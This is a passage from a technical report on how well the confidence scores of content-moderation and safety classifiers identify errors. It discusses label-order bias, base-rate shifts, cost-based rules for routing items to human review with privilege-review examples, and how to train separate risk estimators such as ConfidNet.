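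Dividing scores by a constant doesn't change the order of the items, so this kind of overconfidence mainly hurts operators who choose a threshold without checking it on labelled data. Overconfidence does more damage when the scores bunch at the extremes. Na tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When Na allowed it to wrongly flag only 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones. The reasoning such a model writes may settle the answer before it reaches the verdict. However, Na tested only one reasoning guard and compared it with a model of a different design.

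Hu's reference results offer some evidence that a more accurate model can be worse at ranking its errors by confidence. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that reasons before answering had an error rate of 18.5%, much lower than the original's. But its AURC was 0.121, worse than the 0.096 of Qwen2.5-7B, which made more mistakes.

Token probability can also reflect things unrelated to the content. In Hu's prompt, the letter A meant "flag" and B meant "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters, Llama's false alarms on harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 97% to 33%. OLMo missed 2% of immoral acts instead of 80%, but began flagging 73% of acceptable ones. Both models seem biased towards a particular letter, and a strong bias would raise the token probability whatever the post contains. Hu did not report how confidence changed after the swap. An operator can easily test for this bias by running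 the same items with the labels in both orders.

#### Coded language and missing context

A classifier that relies on words typical of hate speech may label a hateful post without those words harmless with high confidence. One item in Hu's data says that disabled children shouldn't be allowed in public schools. It contains no slur, and OLMo did not flag it. Across the dataset of implicit hate, OLMo missed 72% of the hateful statements.

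However, OLMo missed even more (94%) on a dataset of mostly explicit harms, so its results don't show that implicit language causes the misses. Gemma and Mistral missed 2% or less of the same implicit statements, partly because they also flagged a third or more of the harmless ones. Hu released a confidence score for every item but did not compare the scores for implicit and explicit hate. It is plausible that coded language produces confident errors, as assumed for the hypothetical platform in the previous section, but these results don't show whether it does.

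The evidence on missing context is better. A model given a post without the surrounding conversation can't determine how the missing part would change the answer, and its confidence score may not reflect the gap. In the radiology study, the radiologist's explanation cut confident dangerous errors from 8.0% of answers to 1.6%. Adding a single distracting sentence to the explanation raised them to 2.3%. The report from the automated search improved accuracy but left these errors at 8.0%, and 18 of the 34 models made more of them with the report than without it. The right context helps, but more text can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. The explanation was an ideal case, because its writer knew which option was correct.

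In moderation, useful context includes how the platform decided similar cases. Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev five similar posts with the earlier decision on each. On Bluesky, the AUROC for telling unsafe posts from safe ones rose from 0.893 to 0.936. The same kind of examples lowered Laya's AUROC on offensive tweets from 0.800 to 0.702. These figures measure how well Jev and Laya separated harmful posts from harmless ones, not right answers from wrong ones, so they don't show how many confident errors the examples prevented.

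Context may also help less than people expect. Mazzoni and Failla cite published results for the Reddit task in which GPT-5.2 was right 55.0% of the time when it saw only the comment and 57.7% with the most helpful context. Always answering "no rule broken" would be right 50% of the time.

#### Rare categories and less-represented languages

Training minimises the average loss, which a rare category hardly affects. Suppose one training example in 10,000 belongs to a rare kind of abuse, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 on each of these examples. The loss on each is 6.9, but together they add only 0.0007 to the average. The model can therefore be confidently wrong about the whole category and still have a low average loss.

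The closest evidence on rare categories does not isolate the effect of rarity. One result concerns categories that a model's policy leaves out altogether. ShieldGemma, one of four dedicated safety classifiers that Hu tested, covers only four types of harm. It missed 50.2% of the harmful items and had the worst calibration and AURC of the four classifiers. Jones and colleagues studied toxic comments mentioning Christianity, which made up under 1% of the training examples, but a misleading association also affected the results.

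For less-represented languages, the explanation is still a conjecture. A model trained on little Tamil, for example, may apply patterns it learned from English. Its probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes, and it has no class for "unlike anything in training" unless engineers add one. The raw numbers can therefore be far apart even on text the model can barely interpret. Meta's workers reported that its systems misread context more often outside English, but they provided no confidence scores. Hu's items are all in English, so they can't show whether the explanation holds for other languages or for posts that mix two languages.

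#### Changed traffic and wrong labels

A threshold that works today can fail when the mix of posts changes, even if the classifier and the language stay the same. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the posts are harmful, as in Hu's benchmark. When it flags a post with a confidence of 0.90, the odds that the post is harmful are 9 to 1. On a platform where only 2% of posts are harmful, the odds become

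$$9 \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.18,$$

a probability of about 16%. Five out of six such removals would be mistakes. Confident decisions to leave a post up would become safer, with accuracy rising from 90% to 99.8%. The calculation assumes that harmful posts still resemble the harmful posts in the test, and likewise for harmless ones. It also means that an operator can't read Hu's selective risks as the error rates to expect on a real platform.

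The effect of new kinds of content is harder to calculate in advance. Nahin and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 82.0% to 82.9% on real videos, depending on the threshold, and 76.7% on AI-generated ones. The drop may come from the change in content, but the researchers had also used the real videos to select their training data, which inflates the accuracy on those videos. They did not report how many of the additional mistakes were made with high confidence. Users who adapt to a filter can also cause it to make errors with high confidence.

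Wrong labels in training data teach a model to give high probability to the wrong class. Nahin and colleagues found incorrect labels in SafeWatch, a collection of two million videos labelled mostly by automated means. They kept 48,000 examples that appeared to help the model and reported better accuracy than with the unfiltered data. They did not measure confident errors before and after filtering, so the link between wrong labels and confidence is an inference.

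A wrong label in a test set can make a model's confident, correct answer look like a confident error, as Jones and colleagues found. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items without seeing the original labels. Both mostly agreed with the originals, but on Aegis, one of the seven datasets, each disagreed with about four or five of 25 labels while agreeing closely with the other model. Some of those labels may be wrong, though the two models could share a mistake and 25 items is a small sample. Operators would benefit from having people recheck the labels on a model's most confident apparent errors before concluding that the model was wrong, although careful readers disagree about the right label for some posts, such as heated comments on news sites.

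## What confidence leaves out: the cost of error and human disagreement

Confidence measures how likely a mistake is, not how much harm it would do. Even a perfectly calibrated score can therefore send the wrong items to review when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

Suppose a platform assigns a cost of 1 to removing a harmless post, 5 to leaving a harmful post up, and 0.5 to reviewing a post. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If a post has probability $p$ of being harmful, the expected cost is $5p$ for leaving it up and $1-p$ for removing it. Review has a lower expected cost than leaving the post up when $5p > 0.5$, or $p > 0.1$, and a lower expected cost than removing it when $1-p > 0.5$, or $p < 0.5$. The platform should therefore review posts with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.5, leave up those below 0.1, and remove those above 0.5.

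| Probability of harm | Confidence | Cost of leaving up | Cost of removing | Cost of review | Cheapest action | Action with a confidence threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Leave up | Leave up |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.5 | Review | Leave up |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.5 | Review | Review |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.00 | 0.40 | 0.5 | Remove | Review |
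| 0.90 | 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.5 | Remove | Remove |

A confidence threshold of 0.8 leads to the wrong decision on two of these posts. The classifier is 85% sure that the post at 0.15 is harmless, so the system leaves it up at an expected cost of 0.75, although review would cost 0.5. The system sends the post at 0.60 to a reviewer because the classifier is only 60% sure that it is harmful, although removing it automatically would have an expected cost of only 0.4.

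No other confidence threshold fixes both, because leaving a post up requires a confidence above 0.9 and removing one requires only a confidence above 0.5. If the platform raised its threshold to 0.9, reviewers would see the first post but also every post with a probability of harm between 0.5 and 0.9. If posts were spread evenly over all probabilities, the two-cut-off rule would cost an average of 0.35 per post, compared with 0.42 for the best single confidence threshold. The platform could get the same 0.42 without any reviewers by removing every post with a probability of harm above 1/6. Real posts aren't spread evenly, so the gap will vary by platform.

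When the review budget is limited, reviewers should start with the posts for which automatic decisions have the highest expected cost. The expected cost of the better automatic action is the smaller of $5p$ (leaving the post up) and $1-p$ (removing it). This is highest (0.83) when $p$ is 1/6, so reviewing such a post, which costs 0.5, saves 0.33. Confidence is lowest when $p$ is 0.5, but reviewing a post there saves nothing because removing it also costs 0.5.

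### The general rule

Let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of leaving a harmful post up, $C_{FP}$ the cost of removing a harmless one and $C_R$ the cost of review. The cheapest action is then to

$$\text{leave up if } p < \frac{C_R}{C_{FN}}, \qquad \text{remove if } p > 1-\frac{C_R}{C_{FP}}, \qquad \text{and otherwise review.}$$

Review is only worthwhile for some posts if

$$C_R < \frac{C_{FN}\,C_{FP}}{C_{FN}+C_{FP}},$$

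which is 0.83 in the example. A platform without reviewers should remove posts above $t^* = C_{FP}/(C_{FN}+C_{FP})$, or 1/6 here. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (a different Hu from the author of *Safety-Flag*), derives a more general version, in which the cost of review can also depend on whether the item is harmful.

A single confidence threshold is right when false positives and false negatives cost the same. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the rule for this case, known as Chow's rule after a 1970 paper. If either mistake costs 1 and review costs $c$, items whose probability of being positive is between $c$ and $1-c$ go to review. This is the same as reviewing every item with confidence below $1-c$. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore best when a review costs a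 fifth as much as either mistake.

The probabilities only need to be accurate near the cut-offs. With a cut-off of 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But large errors in the estimates can put items on the wrong side of a cut-off. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performed poorly for this reason and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

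Costs can also vary from post to post. If missing a suicide threat cost 500 units instead of 5, review would be worthwhile once the probability of a threat reached 0.001, so even 0.998 confidence that a post was harmless wouldn't justify leaving it up unread. Confidence doesn't measure that cost, so the platform has to set it by category or train a separate model to estimate it.

### Privilege review in dollars

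Lawyers can express some of these costs in money. In *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani proposed that a lawyer read a document only if the expected cost of deciding it automatically exceeds the cost of review, which they put at about $5.

In one of their examples, attorneys think that disclosing a privileged document carries a 2% chance of forcing a $100,000 settlement, so each disclosure costs $2,000 on average. Withholding too much is also risky, because the other side may challenge the whole review. The attorneys expect that wrongly withholding 20 documents would lead to such a challenge and the same $100,000 settlement, or $5,000 per document. Under the general rule, software could then hand over a document without a person reading it only if the chance that it was privileged was below 0.25%, and withhold one only if the chance that it was not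 privileged was below 0.1%.

In smaller cases, review may not be worth paying for. Oard and colleagues used a simplified model in which the chance of each kind of mistake was always between 5% and 95%. With $125,000 at stake and 10,000 privileged documents, each kind of mistake costs $62.50, so lawyers should read everything. With $3,000 at stake and 5,000 privileged documents, the two kinds of mistake cost $1.50 and $3, so lawyers should read nothing.

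Lawyers can estimate the probability of error by checking a sample of the classifier's decisions at several levels of confidence and applying the error rates they find to the rest. Confidence is therefore still one of the inputs to the cost calculation. The basic model assumes that lawyers never make mistakes, but Oard and colleagues show how to include lawyers' error rates.

Vinjumur (2018) tested a fuller version, MINECORE, in *Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery*. Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur (2018) also published it as a journal article, *Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege*. MINECORE first estimates whether a document is relevant to the lawsuit and whether it is privileged. It then sends the document to a junior lawyer for $1 or a senior lawyer for $5 whenever the expected saving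 exceeds the fee. Two lawyers and a technical specialist supplied the costs of mistakes, each thinking of a case of their own.

The table compares MINECORE with two alternatives. One had lawyers review the same number of documents but chose those with probabilities closest to 0.5, which is effectively routing by low confidence. The other accounted for costs but used no reviewers. The percentages are medians over 120 simulated tasks.

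| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of handing over a privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Cost of treating an ordinary relevant document as privileged | $150 | $10 | $1 |
| Extra cost of routing by low confidence, compared with MINECORE | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| Extra cost of cost-aware automation without reviewers, compared with MINECORE | 29% | 2% | 0% |

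Under the third expert's cost estimates, review never saved money. Paying a senior lawyer to read a document cost $5, while wrongly treating it as privileged cost only $1, so it was cheaper to withhold any doubtful document.

With the first expert's costs, routing by low confidence was more expensive than using no reviewers. The comparison puts confidence routing at a disadvantage, however, because that system also ignored costs when it classified the documents that nobody read. It used a cut-off of 0.5 for them, so the 47% doesn't measure the effect of routing alone. The test also used Reuters news stories, with subject categories standing in for relevance and privilege, and simulated reviewers who were always right.

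### Testing confidence on cost and disagreement

Careful readers disagree about some posts, and this disagreement is separate from the classifier's uncertainty. A classifier could, in principle, predict with certainty that exactly half of all readers would call a comment toxic.

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested whether a model's confidence can be used to identify comments that people disagree about and decisions where an automated error would be serious. The audit covered one unnamed commercial model of the same type as Jev and Laya. It used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, the collection of news-site comments that Jones and colleagues also used. The collection records the share of raters who called each comment toxic, and Yadav oversampled comments for which that share was between 20% and 80%.

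In a single request, the model gave probabilities as answers to ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. The first was whether the comment was toxic. Six covered kinds of toxicity: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexually explicit language. The last three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. The ten answers together cost $0.000025 per comment.

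Confidence came from the first question. The second signal, which Yadav calls the decomposition-spread, came from the six questions about kinds of toxicity. It measures how undecided those six answers are, using the entropy of each probability $q$:

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

Entropy is 0 when $q$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when $q$ is 0.5. The spread is the average entropy over the six values of $q$. For example, two comments might both get a toxicity score of 0.96. On the first, the model assigns 0.95 to insult and 0.02 to everything else, for a spread of 0.17. On the second, it assigns 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.02, for a spread of 0.70. The two comments have the same confidence, but the model's output is much less certain about the kind of toxicity in the second.

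For the disagreement test, Yadav measured how well each signal identified the quarter of comments on which raters were most evenly split. The AUROC in the table therefore measures how well each signal finds disagreement, not errors.

For the cost test, Yadav used the costs from the start of this section: 5 for leaving a toxic comment up, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for review. The AURC in the table averages cost, rather than the error rate, over all levels of coverage.

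| How comments are chosen for review | Finding disagreement (AUROC, higher is better) | Cost (AURC, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Highest spread | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| At random | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| With perfect knowledge of the costs | – | 0.417 |

Confidence was slightly worse than chance at finding comments that raters disagreed about. For example, the model gave a toxicity score of 0.96 to a comment sarcastically thanking another commenter for "demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", but only 59% of raters called it toxic. The spread was much better at finding such comments, but it was hardly better than random choice at reducing cost.

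Confidence did better than the other signal on the cost of error, but achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random choice (0.042 out of 0.129).

### Why confidence did better on cost

Confidence did better mainly because the model's toxicity scores were far too high, in a way that happened to suit the costs. After Yadav recalibrated them against the share of raters who called each comment toxic, a score of 0.5 became 0.24. The model was therefore least confident about comments that about a quarter of raters would call toxic, which is fairly close to the 1/6 at which review saves the most.

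Yadav checked this explanation by ranking comments in three ways after recalibration. Ranking them by distance from 1/6 gave an AURC of 0.504, the same as ranking by the original confidence. Ranking them by the lower of the automatic actions' expected costs gave 0.505. Ranking them by distance from 0.5, which is what confidence measures, gave 0.554, which is worse than random, so recalibration had made confidence a worse guide to cost.

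This is consistent with the earlier point that a monotone recalibration of confidence keeps items in the same order, because Yadav recalibrated the probability that a comment was toxic instead. That keeps comments in order from least to most toxic but changes which of them are near 0.5, where confidence is lowest. In a random sample of ordinary traffic, an average of 49% of raters called a comment toxic when the model scored it at 0.97. Recalibration moves comments like these from high confidence to almost none, and reviewing them saves almost nothing.

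Yadav also compared the two signals under 15 combinations of costs, and confidence beat the spread in 12. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 15 combinations amount to only five comparisons, one for each ratio between the costs of the two mistakes. At any given coverage, both signals send the same number of comments to review, so changing the cost of review can't change which one wins. Confidence won the four comparisons in which missing a toxic comment cost at least three times as much as a wrong removal, and the spread won the one in which it cost twice as much.

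Yadav recommends that operators with calibrated probabilities rank items directly by expected cost. The audit supports this, since expected cost performed as well as confidence without depending on a calibration error that happened to help. But the audit has one author and covers one model, and its results treat the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it was toxic. If half the raters object to a comment, that does not mean removing it has a 50% chance of being a mistake.

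### Where the disagreement result fails

The spread helped less on other samples and models. On 435 comments that several models scored, its AUROC for finding disagreement was 0.61, compared with 0.56 for confidence, a much smaller lead than before. The spread also did better than confidence for a general language model, gpt-oss-120b. Confidence did better for Google's Perspective, a specialised toxicity classifier (0.75 against 0.68), and for both versions of Detoxify, another specialised classifier. Perspective and one version of Detoxify had been trained on Civil Comments, which probably helped.

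The choice of sub-questions also mattered. A spread computed from the three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance. Yadav tried all 20 ways of picking three questions from the six about kinds of toxicity, and every set did better, so the low score wasn't due to using only three questions.

The original six questions also scored only 0.52 on a second dataset, 7,599 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech collection. The model could still tell harmful comments from harmless ones (AUROC 0.81). Yadav attributes the low score to the questions being about toxicity, while raters in this collection disagreed about hate speech. That explanation fits the result with the other three questions, but Yadav did not test it with new questions about hate speech.

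Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, used another method to find disagreement in the same collection. They gave one language model five different instructions, each emphasising harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Under each instruction, the model produced a decision to keep or remove a comment and an explanation. The researchers then measured how similar the explanations were and checked whether at least four of the five decisions matched.

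On 1,000 comments, a signal combining the explanations and votes identified those with the most human disagreement with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in the five votes and 0.61 for the model's stated confidence. When all five versions received the same instructions, the combined signal did no better than the explanations alone, so the gain seems to come from the different points of view. The 0.72 is not directly comparable with Yadav's 0.52 because the samples and measures of disagreement differ. The method needs five written answers per comment, which makes it much harder to use on every post.

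### Who sets the costs

Whoever sets the costs of error also decides what share of raters must call a comment toxic before it is removed. For example, a platform with no reviewers might treat that share as the probability that the comment is toxic. If it considers missing a toxic comment five times as bad as removing an acceptable one, it removes any comment that more than a sixth of raters call toxic. If it considers the two errors equally bad, removal takes a majority. Better data can't show how the errors should be weighed, and Yadav describes the costs as a contested value choice.

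The people harmed by errors may not be the ones who decide how much each error counts. A company may count lost advertising, fines and the expense of handling appeals, but may not count the harm to the woman whose post exposing racist abuse was removed. In a lawsuit, the client who pays for the review is also harmed by a bad disclosure, though withholding too much harms the opponent.

Even experts struggle to put a figure on the cost of an error. The three experts in Vinjumur's study gave estimates that differed by a factor of 150 for the cost of wrongly treating a document as privileged. They were thinking of different cases, so they didn't necessarily disagree, but Vinjumur also reports that people often find it hard to express an uncertain loss in the same units as a review fee. Oard and colleagues suggest rerunning the calculation with different assumptions. An operator who did this could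 see which items go to review under any plausible set of costs and for which items the decision depends on a disputed figure.

### Whether contested posts need review

Under the cost rule, disagreement alone doesn't justify review. If half of raters call a comment toxic, removing it automatically has a cost of 0.5, the same as asking a reviewer. Yadav still recommends that platforms use a signal tested against human disagreement to find contested posts and send them to people, because satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language most need human judgment.

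How much a reviewer can add depends on why people disagree. In one comment in Wawer and Chudziak's data, the writer complains that "these people" are "destroying everything we built". The model's output was to remove the comment when told to focus on harm or community norms, and to keep it when told to focus on free expression or the law. The raters were split too. They may have weighed harm and free expression differently, or they may have disagreed because they couldn't see whom the comment was about. A reviewer who can read the rest of the conversation may be able to find out who "these people" are. Wawer and Chudziak say their method can't distinguish between these explanations.

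If people disagree about values, a single reviewer mostly adds one more opinion. On a comment that divides people evenly, two randomly chosen reviewers would disagree half the time. Sending the comment to one reviewer makes someone accountable for the decision, which may matter to the user, but another user with an almost identical comment could get the opposite result. For posts like these, it may be better to have a panel settle the policy question once and apply its answer to similar posts. Neither study tested whether reviewing contested posts leads to better decisions, and Wawer and Chudziak say a trial with human reviewers should come before any claim that their method is ready for use.

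## How to train a separate risk estimate

An operator trains a separate risk estimate on past decisions that people have checked, so the estimate can learn which kinds of item the classifier gets wrong, even when the classifier is confident. The estimate's meaning depends on what the operator trained it to predict.

### Choosing a target

The table shows five possible targets and the value each takes for three decisions based on earlier examples. In these decisions, a classifier removed the woman's post exposing racist abuse, correctly flagged an explicit suicide threat, and disclosed a dull email containing one sentence of legal advice. In the formulas, $\hat y$ is the class the classifier chose and $y$ is the correct class.

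| Target | Formula | Post wrongly removed | Threat correctly flagged | Email wrongly disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 1 if $\hat y \neq y$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability the classifier gave to the true class | $p_y$ | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Cost of the error | $C(\hat y, y)$, which is 0 if the answer is right | 1 | 0 | 200 |
| Sensitivity of the subject | 1 if the subject is sensitive, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
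| Gain from a second decider | 1 if only the second is right, −1 if only the first is, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last value for the email is 0 because, in this example, a hurried lawyer would have missed the advice too.

A model trained on the first target estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong, $P(\hat y \neq y \mid x)$. On the hypothetical platform with coded language, an ideal model would score allowed posts in coded language 0.09 and other allowed posts 0.001, although the classifier's confidence was 0.997 for all of them. But this target gives the wrongly removed post and the wrongly disclosed email the same value, so the operator still has to account for how harmful each mistake is.

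Training on cost directly makes the model predict the expected decision cost. The drawback is that a few very expensive mistakes can dominate training, and the operator needs a new model whenever the costs change. If the model predicts only error, the operator can change the costs without retraining. Hu used a similar weighting to compare whole moderation models:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

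Here $\pi$ is the share of content that is harmful, FA and Miss are the model's false alarm and miss rates, and $\lambda$ is the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest weighted error in most conditions, but OLMo-2-7B did when harmful content was rare, and Gemma-2-9B did when harmful content was common and misses were weighted heavily.

Sensitivity labels don't depend on the classifier, so they stay valid when the operator replaces it. The operator also doesn't need to collect any of the classifier's errors. But a sensitivity score would miss the mistake in the email.

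The last target matters when the next decider also makes mistakes. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) describes systems where a small language model passes some prompts to a larger one. Its training label is 1 only if the large model is right and the small one is wrong. This label leaves out cases where the large model would replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which the table's target marks as −1. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) adds that if the second model's outputs are hard to predict, the trained score may be no different from the first model's confidence. When the second decider is a person, the operator also needs a separate source of correct answers, because otherwise the reviewer's answers count as correct by definition. Learning-to-defer methods build the comparison between the two deciders into the system's training.

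### ConfidNet and the true-class probability

According to Corbière and colleagues, Blatz and others trained a model in 2004 to tell correct machine translations from incorrect ones. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet, the usual starting point for deep neural networks. ConfidNet predicts the second target in the table, the probability that the classifier gave to the true class.

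The probability a model gives the true class is more informative than its confidence. If this probability is above 1/2, the model's answer must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If there are $K$ classes and it is below $1/K$, the answer must be wrong, because another class must have a higher probability. However, an operator can't look up this probability without knowing the right answer. ConfidNet only predicts it, so an output above 1/2 doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

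ConfidNet is a stack of five small layers attached to the classifier's second-to-last layer. It learns to predict the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Training minimises the squared difference between its prediction and that probability while the classifier stays fixed. The researchers then copied the classifier's earlier layers and adjusted the copy for this prediction task, which left the classifier's answers unchanged.

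In *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), Corbière and colleagues averaged the results over five training runs. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting errors, in percent. This area is large when the answers with the lowest scores are mostly errors.

| Images | Confidence | ConfidNet trained on the classifier's own training data | ConfidNet trained on held-out data |
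|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), simple network | 47.3 | 59.7 | 38.2 |
| Digits (MNIST), convolutional network | 36.1 | 45.5 | 31.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 46.2 | 48.6 | 43.2 |
| Objects in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 48.4 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| Objects in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 71.3 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

The standard version, trained on the classifier's own data, beat confidence in all five tests, though the gains in AUROC were smaller, between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, running the classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off gave a lower AURC than ConfidNet (0.101 against 0.108). None of the images were sensitive content, and some later studies did not find that this kind of estimate beats plain confidence.

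Corbière and colleagues also trained the same network to predict only whether the answer was right. This lowered the result from 49.9 to 48.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 50.7 to 50.0 on house numbers, though the second difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. They suggest that the true-class probability helps when errors are few because it is more detailed than a yes-or-no label. However, the true-class probability is not the probability of an error. If a classifier gives 0.60 to the right class on each of 100 similar posts, the target is 0.60 for all of them, even though none is a mistake.

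### Predictions on new items

To train a risk estimate, an operator first needs the classifier's predictions on items it was not trained on. Training fits a classifier to its examples, so it makes fewer mistakes on them and is usually more confident. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images and 66.0% of held-out ones. A risk model trained on only those training images would learn from an error rate of about 4% instead of 34%.

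The model also makes different kinds of mistakes on its training data than on new content. Many of the mistakes it still makes on training data may come from wrong labels or very unusual items, and none would involve coded language that appeared after training.

ConfidNet's results seem to contradict this, because training on held-out data did worse in four of the five tests. The likely reason is that the held-out data contained fewer errors to learn from. The researchers held out only 10% of the images, and their digit classifiers were at least 97% accurate. At 97%, 10,000 images would give 270 errors in the 9,000 used for training and 30 in the 1,000 held out. For CIFAR-100, the corresponding numbers are about 400 and 340, and training on held-out data did equally well.

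Cross-fitting gives an operator predictions on items left out of training, without permanently setting any aside. The operator divides the labelled items into five parts, trains a classifier on four and records its predictions on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been left out once. The recorded mistakes come from five slightly different classifiers, so the operator should still check the finished risk estimate on the classifier it will use.

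A language model that classifies from a prompt hasn't been trained on the operator's labels, so any labelled item can be used to train the risk estimate. The exception is items from public datasets, which may have been in the model's original training data.

### Labels for confident decisions

People then have to check whether each prediction was right, preferably by labeling the content without seeing the prediction. They also have to check some of the confident predictions, because otherwise the risk model has no training data on how often those are wrong.

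On the hypothetical platform, a random sample of 10,000 allowed posts would contain about 30 harmful ones, 20 of them in coded language. Harmful posts are rare in real samples too. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) labelled 2.7% of a random sample of posts from Bluesky, a social network, as unsafe.

An operator can find more errors by sampling some parts of the platform more heavily. For example, it might check one in 10 posts from newly formed communities and one in 1,000 elsewhere. It would then give each sampled post from the new communities a weight of 10 and each of the others a weight of 1,000, so that the sample represents all the traffic. The operator still needs the random sample elsewhere because nobody knows in advance where all the errors are.

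*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a deployed system that follows part of this procedure. The system accepts a language model's label if the score is very high or very low and sends the rest to people. Quality checkers sample the accepted labels at the same rate as human labels, and labels corrected on appeal go back into training. The labels are used to train other moderation models and to measure how common violations are, but a label by itself does not cause a video to be removed.

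### Inputs

The risk model needs inputs that help it distinguish the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. If the classifier has two classes and the risk model receives only their probabilities, the risk model can't tell apart two posts with the same decision and confidence. It can also use the text, the classifier's hidden states (the numbers its layers compute before the answer), the conversation around a post, and the post's source and policy category.

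*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) gives some idea of which inputs might help. It examined the non-hateful tweets among those a classifier had scored in the top 0.5% for hate. The largest group, 38% of all top-scoring tweets on average across languages, was merely offensive. Most of the others quoted or mentioned hate, or depended on context or spelling. The surrounding conversation might help a risk model with quotations, though the study did not train one.

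Language is another possible input to the risk estimate. In the short-video system, the false positive rate was 13.2% in the language group with the weakest results, against a comparison figure of 8.6%. Including language or source lets the estimate reflect these differences, but it can also subject everyone in a group to more review, including users whose posts the classifier handles well.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a risk model on actual moderation decisions. Their language model answers "no", "yes", "inconclusive evidence" (such as a missing transcript or an ambiguous video frame) or "inconclusive definition" (a gap in the policy). The risk model uses these answers, the language model's stated confidence and several measures of the token probabilities to predict whether the moderation decision is correct. Cases with unclear evidence can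 then go to a senior reviewer, and cases with unclear definitions to the people who write the policy.

The researchers tested the method with versions of Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen on two moderation datasets and reported a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than with single measures of uncertainty. They also found that asking the model to reason first inflated its confidence, so they left those inputs out. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, which helped develop the method, so an independent test would be useful.

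### Handling rare errors

The number of errors usually limits a risk model more than the number of items. In one of the datasets that Bachar and colleagues used, the classifier was wrong on 10–20% of 1,500 items, or only 150 to 300 mistakes. They chose ridge regression, a simple linear model that penalises large weights, partly because a more flexible model could memorise so few examples.

They also removed some of the correct decisions from the training data, so that errors made up a larger share. This helps the model learn what errors look like but makes its risk scores too high unless the operator corrects them. Suppose a classifier makes 900 correct decisions and 100 mistakes, and training keeps all the mistakes but only 100 of the correct decisions. The odds of an error in the training set are then nine times too high. If the model estimates a 50% chance that a decision is wrong, the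 odds are 1 to 1. Dividing by nine gives odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance.

### Calibration and a test on later data

The operator can correct the scores on a separate sample with the natural share of errors. Bachar and colleagues calibrated theirs and then chose the threshold that minimised a cost formula on held-out decisions:

$$C = c_{\text{mis}}\,M + (c_{\text{rev}} - c_{\text{mis}})\,K + c_{\text{rev}}\,U$$

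Here $M$ is the number of missed errors, $K$ the number of errors caught by review, $U$ the number of unnecessary reviews, and $c_{\text{mis}}$ and $c_{\text{rev}}$ are the costs of a mistake and a review. The formula adds the cost of a mistake for each missed error and subtracts it for each caught error, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. In the paper's example, a review costs 64% as much as a mistake. If reviewers are always right, review should therefore be worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 64%, but the formula puts the threshold at 32%. An operator should leave out the subtraction.

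The final test should use decisions made later than any in the training data. A random split can put copies of the same viral post in both the training and test sets, and it can't show how well the estimate works on new slang. An operator might train on January to April, calibrate on May and test on June, using randomly sampled confident decisions as well as reviewed ones.

### A trained score for a language model's answers

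*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) tested trained estimates on question answering. Gemma 2, a small open language model with 2 billion parameters, answered questions mostly from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer appears in a given passage. Software checked the answers against reference answers. The researchers trained the estimates on 74,873 answers and tested them on 10,705 others, of which 81% were correct.

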